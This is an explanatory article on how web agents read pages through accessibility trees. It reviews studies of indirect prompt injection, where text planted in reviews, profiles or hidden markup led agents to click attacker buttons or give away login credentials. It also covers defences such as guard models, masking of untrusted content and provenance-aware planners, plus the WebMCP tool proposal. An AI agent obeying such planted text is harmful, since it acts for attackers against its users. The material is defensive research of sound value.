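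Not all of this text is meant to harm users. Site operators placed 81% of the instructions in the main sample, often to stop AI systems from copying their content or to make bots reveal themselves.

To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of them. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, and 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The researchers think structure helps a model detect that an instruction is out of place. However, a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long, and a model can't follow an instruction in a run that produces no summary. Summarising is also easier to protect than acting, because a model that only summarises can't press buttons on the page.

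### Two tests of planted text

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, tested text tuned to one model, the small open Llama-3.1-8B. They added the text to the accessibility trees of five real websites and gave the trees to an agent running on that model. On each site, they tried 200 user instructions, and the agent took the attacker's chosen action in at least 83% of cases.

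The attack was weaker on pages it hadn't been tuned for. On 11 unfamiliar login pages, the agent gave away both the username and the password on three, and one or the other on three more. The texts tuned for the five websites also failed against two other small models. The 83% is therefore a result for a weak model facing an attacker who has prepared for exactly that model. Johnson and colleagues didn't test screenshots, so their results can't show whether the tree makes agents easier to attack than other inputs do.

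*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test on copies of six sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The researchers planted text in fields that ordinary users can edit, such as reviews and profiles. The agents received only the accessibility tree, and an attack counted as successful if the agent clicked a planted link or button. Six models, all released in 2025, each faced 630 combinations of task and attack. The attacks succeeded 25% of the time on average, ranging from 13% with GPT-5 to 43% with DeepSeek-R1.

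The planted element's role strongly affected how often agents clicked it. In a paired test on the email site, three models clicked planted buttons in 46% to 66% of attempts and planted links in 6% to 9%. Similarly, agents in the newspaper experiment ignored image banners until the banners contained real buttons. A site that lets people post reviews should therefore make sure that nothing they write can become a working button.

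### What 105 attempts can show

Korgul and colleagues also checked whether adding a screenshot changes the result. On the calendar site, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the planted text in 9 of 104 attempts (8.7%) with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) with the tree and a screenshot. The difference isn't statistically significant.

The two inputs may still differ in safety. With samples this small, the results are compatible with anything from about 6 percentage points fewer successful attacks with a screenshot to about 10 points more. The test could easily miss an effect large enough to prevent two-thirds of the successful attacks or double them. The results are evidence against a very large effect, such as a rise to 25%. Researchers would need about 500 attempts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that screenshots halve the rate. The 105 attempts also came from only three tasks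 on one site, so they provide less evidence than 105 unrelated tasks would.

TRAP's comparison has two other limits that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The agent had the tree in both conditions, so the comparison can't show what would happen without it. The planted text was also visible on the page, so the screenshot contained the same words as the tree. A screenshot should help most when the tree contains something that isn't on the screen, and TRAP didn't test that. The agent also completed few of its assigned tasks, 12.5% with the tree alone and 8.6% with the tree and screenshot.

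### What misleads a blind listener

Blind users have long faced a milder form of this problem in advertisements. Kodandaram, Sunkara and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Deceptive Dark-Pattern Web Advertisements for Blind Screen-Reader Users*, interviewed 18 blind people who browse the web daily. Eleven said that advertisements that blended in with the surrounding content often deceived them. One described travel sites where the advertisements had the same structure as the search results.

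Twelve participants found it hard to tell where an advertisement ended. An advertisement may consist of several links, images and buttons, each of which opens another site. If nothing in the accessibility tree identifies it as an advertisement, it can mislead a listener even if it contains no false words, like the one in the original lamp shop. Participants had bought the wrong products, booked hotels for the wrong dates and installed viruses.

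*Accessibility Issues in Ad-Driven Web Applications* (2024) used an image-recognition model to compare advertising images with their alt text, and found that the alt text misrepresented 27% of the images. This kind of comparison can't show whether the alt text was deliberately misleading or just badly written.

For someone listening to a page, it may not matter much whether a misleading label is careless or deliberate. In *Inaccessible and Deceptive*, Lewis, Martinez and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who use screen readers or similar technology, and many described careless labelling that had the same effect as a trick. One used a dental website where the submit and cancel buttons were both labelled "submit". Another tried to message an Uber driver and cancelled the ride by mistake, because the app had moved the cancel button, made it look like the message button, and given it no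 label.

There is little evidence about which aids help. Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed 18 people, 15 of whom didn't use an ad blocker, mainly because they found it hard to install or configure with a screen reader. The other three used one and were expert users.

The researchers built a program that detects deceptive advertisements from their text, images and links. It scored 0.88 on 20 live pages, where 1 means it finds every deceptive advertisement and raises no false alarms. They suggest using it to add spoken descriptions or links that skip past the advertisements, but haven't tested either with blind users. One advertisement may have escaped detection partly because it had an ARIA attribute, which most deceptive advertisements lacked. Tidy markup is weak evidence that an advertisement is honest, especially if advertisers learn that agents respond to it.

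Many blind people ask someone who can see. Some participants in the advertising study wouldn't open an advertisement without a friend or relative present. Seven of the 16 people Lewis and colleagues interviewed sometimes used visual interpreting services, in which a sighted person describes the screen remotely. One paid for 30 minutes a month and used them sparingly.

### Comparing the tree with the screen

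An agent could check the accessibility tree against a screenshot, much as a blind user can ask a sighted helper what is on the screen. But many mismatches between the tree and the screen are harmless. In the form that Vardanyan describes, the tree has "Required question" where the screen has an asterisk, and it leaves out the visible hint "Your answer". A program that flagged every difference would flag this field twice, even though it isn't misleading.

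Some guard programs look for malicious instructions instead of mismatches. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read each page's HTML and screenshot while the agent works. It needs both because instructions drawn into an image are missing from the HTML text, and those hidden in the HTML don't show in the screenshot. They report that the model catches nearly every attack in several outside benchmarks, with few false alarms.

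General-purpose models can do this job too, but false alarms are a problem. In the same tests, Gemini 3 Flash caught 96.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97.4% but wrongly flagged about 17%. The harmless pages had innocent messages added to them, which made them difficult to classify, so false-alarm rates should be lower on ordinary pages. But if only one page in many thousands contains an attack, even a 1% false-alarm rate would make nearly every alarm false.

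A check limited to buttons that spend money or send personal data might be more practical. Before an agent presses one, its software could compare the button's name with a picture of the button. This would catch a button that displays "Cancel" but is named "Submit", without flagging every asterisk on the page. None of these studies tested such a check, and it wouldn't stop attacks like TRAP's, where the planted text is visible.

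### Dropping text that nobody can see

Agent software could instead remove everything from the tree that isn't visible on the screen. This would remove many of the hidden instructions found on real pages, but also labels written for screen readers.

For example, if the lamp shop's basket button showed only an icon, its name might come entirely from an `aria-label`, and without that label the agent would receive an unnamed button. This would happen often, since many buttons on real sites get their names this way. "Required question" would disappear as well. Developers write this text for people who can't see the screen, so it isn't suspicious just because it's invisible.

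Software could keep invisible text when it names a visible control and drop it elsewhere. The basket button would keep its name, but the agent would lose hidden headings and explanations. An instruction planted in a button's name would also still reach the agent. Deleting the whole button to block the instruction could leave the agent stuck, as happened when a filter removed the buttons for closing pop-ups.

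Any such filter should change only the agent's copy of the tree. If a site owner deleted hidden labels from the page itself to protect agents, blind visitors would lose those labels too.

### Marking who supplied what

Another approach is to tell the agent which parts of a page come from someone other than the site's owner. The tree often lacks this information. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, Ahn and Lee (2026) placed one web document inside another in an Android app and inspected the accessibility interface's output. The output identified the app but not the document each piece of text came from, so software reading it couldn't tell an embedded advertisement from the page around it.

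Site owners can add the missing labels. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, the owner marks areas such as reviews and advertisements, and the agent receives a placeholder such as "user comment" instead of their contents. To get information from a review, the agent queries a separate model whose output is limited to a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. These formats can't carry an instruction, and none of the attacks in the tests succeeded.

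Masking raised the typical cost of a task by 5% to 84%, but about 15% of tasks became cheaper. The researchers think those tasks became cheaper because the agent had less clutter to process. If so, hiding other people's content can reduce distraction as well as improve security.

The masking has to cover both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. *Secure-CUA* (2026) places solid blocks over untrusted areas in the screenshot and also clears their accessibility labels. It relies on rules written by hand for each application, with 66 entries for GitLab alone. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) has a model propose the rules without reading the page's text, so the text can't influence them. But the method works from the accessibility tree, which the paper reports is incomplete and sometimes wrong.

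Labels also depend on the site owner knowing what is on the page. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, recorded which script had created or changed each element on 1,270 home pages. Browsers normally treat anything an outside company's script writes into a page as the site's own content, so they missed 58.7% of the elements that outside companies had supplied or altered, and 86% of the pages had at least one such element.

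Iqbal used these records to build an agent planner called INTACT. It shows the model one element at a time, so text in an advertisement can't affect the decision about the "Buy" button, and it asks the user before acting on anything from an outside company. In a test on 1,091 pages, the model was instructed to act as if the attacker had already persuaded it. A planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, and each of those would only have led to a request for the user's permission.

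When there was no attack, INTACT would have asked for permission in about 10% of tasks, and about half of those involved cookie dialogs. It took 83 seconds to plan a task, while the ordinary planner took 2.5 seconds. A model acting as judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 5% of the ordinary planner's.

INTACT treats everything the site's own server delivers as trusted, so it would count a customer review stored by the lamp shop as the shop's own content. Owners' labels can cover reviews, and records of scripts can catch advertisements the owner doesn't know about, so the two methods work better together. Neither method helps when the site's operator planted the instruction.

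Some of these labels could also help blind users, depending on how the owner adds them. *SPIDES* (2026) lets trusted sites mark reviews as untrusted with custom `data-` attributes, which browsers don't include in the accessibility tree, so a screen reader wouldn't announce them. The "Advertisement" region in the repaired lamp shop is in the tree, so it's available to both blind users and agents. The shop has to write that label itself, because an advertiser who wants to pass for the shop would leave it out.

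## Whether agents should get a separate interface

A site could give agents a list of actions to call directly, such as "search lamps" or "add to basket", instead of repairing its pages so that agents can read them. In the most detailed comparison so far, agents using such interfaces were about five times faster and cost half as much or less. However, they completed only slightly more purchases and still picked the wrong products. Accessibility specialists also worry that site owners will maintain the actions and neglect the page.

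### Six principles for an agent's interface

Lù and colleagues call their version of this idea an agentic web interface and give six principles for designing one. It should follow a common standard, leave people in control, be safe, give the agent the information it needs and no more, be cheap to host, and be easy for developers to maintain.

Their suggestions include letting a user pause an agent halfway through a task and change the instructions, having a gallery send small versions of its images first, and making agents wait in a queue when a site is busy so that they don't slow it down for people.

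They consider the Model Context Protocol (MCP) useful but not enough, partly because it doesn't keep track of what the agent has already received. An agent with a list of white shoes would have to request the whole list again to get it sorted by price. MCP also lets each site define its own functions, so one coding platform might require the owner's name to fetch a file, while another might require a project number.

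### WebMCP, step by step

WebMCP, a proposal led by engineers at Google and Microsoft, follows some of these principles. It borrows MCP's idea of a "tool" (a function with a name, a description and defined inputs), but the tools run inside the web page.

A developer can turn an ordinary form into a tool by adding two attributes. The lamp shop's search form might look like this:

```html
<form toolname="search_lamps"
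      tooldescription="Search the shop's lamps"
      action="/search">
  <label for="q">Search lamps</label>
  <input type="text" id="q" name="query">
  <button>Search</button>
</form>
```

The browser converts the form into a short description for the agent, roughly as follows:

```json
{
  "name": "search_lamps",
  "description": "Search the shop's lamps",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
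    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string", "description": "Search lamps" }
    }
  }
}
```

The browser takes a field's description from its label, unless the developer provides a separate description for agents (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026, *Declarative API*). If the field has neither, the browser uses its `aria-description`.

When the agent calls the tool, the browser moves the focus to the form, fills it in and draws a dashed outline around it. The user then presses the submit button, unless the developer has added an attribute that submits the form automatically. The page's script can also return a result to the agent.

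For anything that isn't a form, the developer registers a tool in JavaScript:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "add_to_basket",
  description: "Add the Arc desk lamp to the basket",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { quantity: { type: "integer", minimum: 1 } },
    required: ["quantity"]
  },
  execute: ({ quantity }) => buy(quantity)
});
```

The agent can now order two lamps without finding the "Buy" button or closing the cookie dialog. The user sees this happen only if `buy()` updates the page. A script can change the basket without changing anything on the screen, though Google describes tools as running visibly. A site can ask the user to confirm a purchase first, but it doesn't have to.

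Because the page stays open, a tool can sort a list already on it, which addresses one of Lù and colleagues' complaints about MCP. But each site still chooses its own tool names and inputs, and an agent has to visit a site to find out whether it has any tools.

### Where the proposal stands

WebMCP is an experimental browser feature, not a web standard. In June 2026 Google opened an origin trial that lets real sites use it for a limited time. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) schedules the trial for Chrome versions 149 to 156, with an estimated release in version 157.

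Apple's Safari team formally opposed WebMCP that same month. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has been more sympathetic, and Google has been changing the design to win its support. W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews new web features, has not agreed on a position. An interim comment from October in the public record of its review, W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), recognises WebMCP's value but lists concerns that its developers should address before release.

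The same record includes usage figures from Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who edits the specification. By August, pages in the trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form tools about 20,000 times. Farolino takes this as a sign that developers prefer JavaScript. But the figures are for registrations, not developers, so a few large companies could account for most of the total. Shopify, for example, was installing several tools on a large number of its merchants' shops.

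### The same shopping tasks through four interfaces

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, compared pages with three alternatives. They built four simulated electronics shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a particular processor or buying a product. Four models from 2025 attempted the tasks in each of these ways:

- **Pages.** The agent read each page's accessibility tree, clicked links and filled in forms.
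- **Tools.** Each shop had its own MCP functions for searching, filling a basket and checking out.
- **Questions.** The agent sent each shop a question in plain language and received products in a format common to all the shops. It used tools to buy them.
- **Search index.** The agent searched a cleaned-up copy of all the shops' pages and used separate functions to buy things.

| Interface | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
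|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 57% | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| Tools | 62% | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| Questions | 64% | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 s |
| Search index | 68% | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 s |

Each completed task cost about $0.91 with pages, $0.44 with tools and $0.16 with questions. Agents using pages needed 23 steps on average, because even for a simple search they had to find the form, fill it in and read the results.

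The differences in success are smaller and less consistent. On the 15 tasks that involved a basket or checkout, the four models together completed 46 of 60 attempts with pages and 49 of 60 with tools. GPT-5 did better with tools on these tasks, but GPT-4.1 completed all 15 with pages and only 11 with tools.

Tools also didn't help GPT-5 with harder searches. When the request was vague, such as a compact keyboard for working remotely, it completed 60% of the tasks with pages and 47% with tools. When it had to find the cheapest suitable product, it completed 75% with pages and 69% with tools. It did better with tools when the request was specific, completing 87% with tools and 74% with pages.

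Some of the improvement probably came from better search. Agents using pages relied on the shops' ordinary search boxes, while the other three interfaces used a newer method that matches products by meaning. A shop could use that method in its normal search box, which would help people too. The search index also did best overall without the shops declaring any search tools, so a separate interface isn't the only way to save agents time.

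Steiner and colleagues examined the mistakes that two of the models made when using tools instead of pages. Wrong answers were usually close to correct, such as a pair of memory sticks instead of a single one, or an offer slightly above the lowest price. Agents rarely failed at checkout, but they sometimes bought the wrong version of a product. Agents therefore still seem to confuse similar products when they use tools, as they do on ordinary pages. Steiner and colleagues did not analyze mistakes made on pages in the same way, so the study can't show which mistakes the tools prevented.

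The experiment also didn't test WebMCP, because the shops' tools ran on servers, outside any web page. Idan Levin, whose company published a benchmark of WebMCP, told the TAG that agents operating pages used about 5 to 10 times as many tokens as agents using WebMCP and took 4 to 5 times as long. The difference in speed is close to what Steiner and colleagues found. Neither comparison tested a page before and after its markup was repaired, so neither shows how much of the gap good markup could close.

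### Would better HTML be enough?

Safari's developers argue that an action an agent finds hard to use is "a gap in the page's own semantics" (quoted in Grigsby, 2026, *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*). They would fix the gap in HTML and ARIA, so that people, assistive technology and agents all benefit.

Farolino (2026) asked the TAG for evidence that richer HTML could match tools, and pointed out that Siri operates Mac applications through actions their developers declare, even though those applications are known for good accessibility. Apple still needed declared actions despite good semantics, but that doesn't prove websites need them.

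HTML is also limited in what it can express. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on Shopify's shops, listed tools for managing orders, showing a product variant and searching a shop's policies. Standards bodies would struggle to define an HTML element for every such action. Levin added that HTML rich enough to describe any action, with its inputs and results, would amount to a set of tools anyway.

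Better HTML can reduce misunderstandings, but an agent still has to read the page, act, wait and read it again. Tools shorten that process, so the strongest arguments for them are speed and cost. They could also make agents less easily distracted, because an agent that calls `add_to_basket` doesn't have to read the advertisements. But it will probably still need the page for anything the shop hasn't provided a tool for. In an earlier experiment described in *Building the Web for Agents* (2025), agents with both web pages and programming interfaces did better than agents with pages alone.

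### More text to trust

An agent chooses a tool by its name and description, which the site's developer writes. *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, on hidde.blog, reports Safari's objection that, in the specification's words, there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". A dishonest shop could offer a tool called `check_stock` that places an order.

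Buttons can be misleading too, but a user watching the agent may notice a strange one. Tool descriptions aren't on the screen, and the TAG notes that users might have to ask the agent which tools a page has.

Google (2026) recommends two labels in its security advice. One marks a tool that only reads information, so an agent may not need the user's permission to use it. The other marks results that contain other people's text, such as customer reviews. The second label would give agents a record of which text came from outsiders, which the accessibility tree often lacks. Both labels depend on the site being honest, so an agent shouldn't skip asking for permission just because an unfamiliar shop calls its tool read-only.

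### What happened with text-only pages

In the 1990s and 2000s, some sites offered blind visitors a separate text-only version instead of fixing the main one. W3C's first accessibility guidelines, published in 1999, allowed separate versions only as a last resort, because owners generally updated them less often than the main pages. United States federal rules from 2001 set the same limit and required agencies to update a text-only page whenever the main page changed.

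WCAG still lets an inaccessible page pass if it has an accessible alternative, but the alternative must offer the same information and functions and be just as current. In a post summarised by daily.dev, an accessibility specialist warns site owners not to treat WebMCP as such an alternative. A shop whose WebMCP tools handle searching and ordering but not returns would not meet WCAG's conditions. People also can't use the tools without an agent or other software that supports them.

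Tools can fall out of date, just as text-only pages can. If the lamp shop limits orders to five lamps and changes only the form, the agent's tool will still accept six. A form tool is less likely to have this problem, because the browser builds the tool's inputs from the form. A JavaScript tool is also safer if it calls the same function as the button, as `add_to_basket` does.

Text-only pages had few users, so site owners had little commercial reason to maintain them. But if agents bring in many orders, owners may maintain the tools built for agents and let the page decline instead. Grenier wrote in March 2026 that if agents take the shortest path, the interfaces people build won't be accessible. Some W3C TAG members also fear that WebMCP removes the incentive to build accessible pages, so they want its developers to finish the form version before releasing the JavaScript one.

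Klepper and Beaufort's sample support form, in Google's own documentation, is a small example of how a separate interface for agents could hide accessibility problems. The form's labels point to ids that none of its fields have, and its drop-down menu has no label. An agent still receives inputs called `firstName` and `lastName`, along with a description of what the menu is for. A screen-reader user would find three fields without names. The mistakes are probably an oversight, but a developer who tested the form only with an agent might never notice them.

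### Could tools help blind people directly?

Supporters of WebMCP reply that assistive technology could use the same tools. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, lists assistive technologies among the software that can call these tools. A screen reader could offer "Search lamps" and "Add to basket" as commands, which might save a blind customer dozens of key presses. Each tool can have a title written for people, so the screen reader could read that aloud instead of an internal name like `add_to_basket`.

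So far this is only a possibility. The accessibility section was empty in an April 2026 copy of the draft. One of WebMCP's original developers told the TAG that other technology could use the tools but wasn't necessarily the focus. A screen reader would also need a way to ask the user for each input, such as the number of lamps, and to read out the result.

A separate interface could also help blind users by giving site owners somewhere else to put text meant for agents. In minutes from W3C (2026), its accessibility reviewers worry, as Roselli does, that site owners will stuff the accessibility tree with keywords. The reviewers wanted WebMCP to stay out of the tree, and according to W3C (2026) minutes from two weeks later, WebMCP's developers had agreed.

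Blind people who use agents will still need accessible pages to check an order or take over when something goes wrong. In the lamp shop, the tool and the "Buy" button both call `buy()`, which writes a confirmation in the page's status message. A blind customer whose agent orders a lamp would therefore hear "Arc desk lamp added to basket" from the screen reader and wouldn't need to rely on the agent's report.
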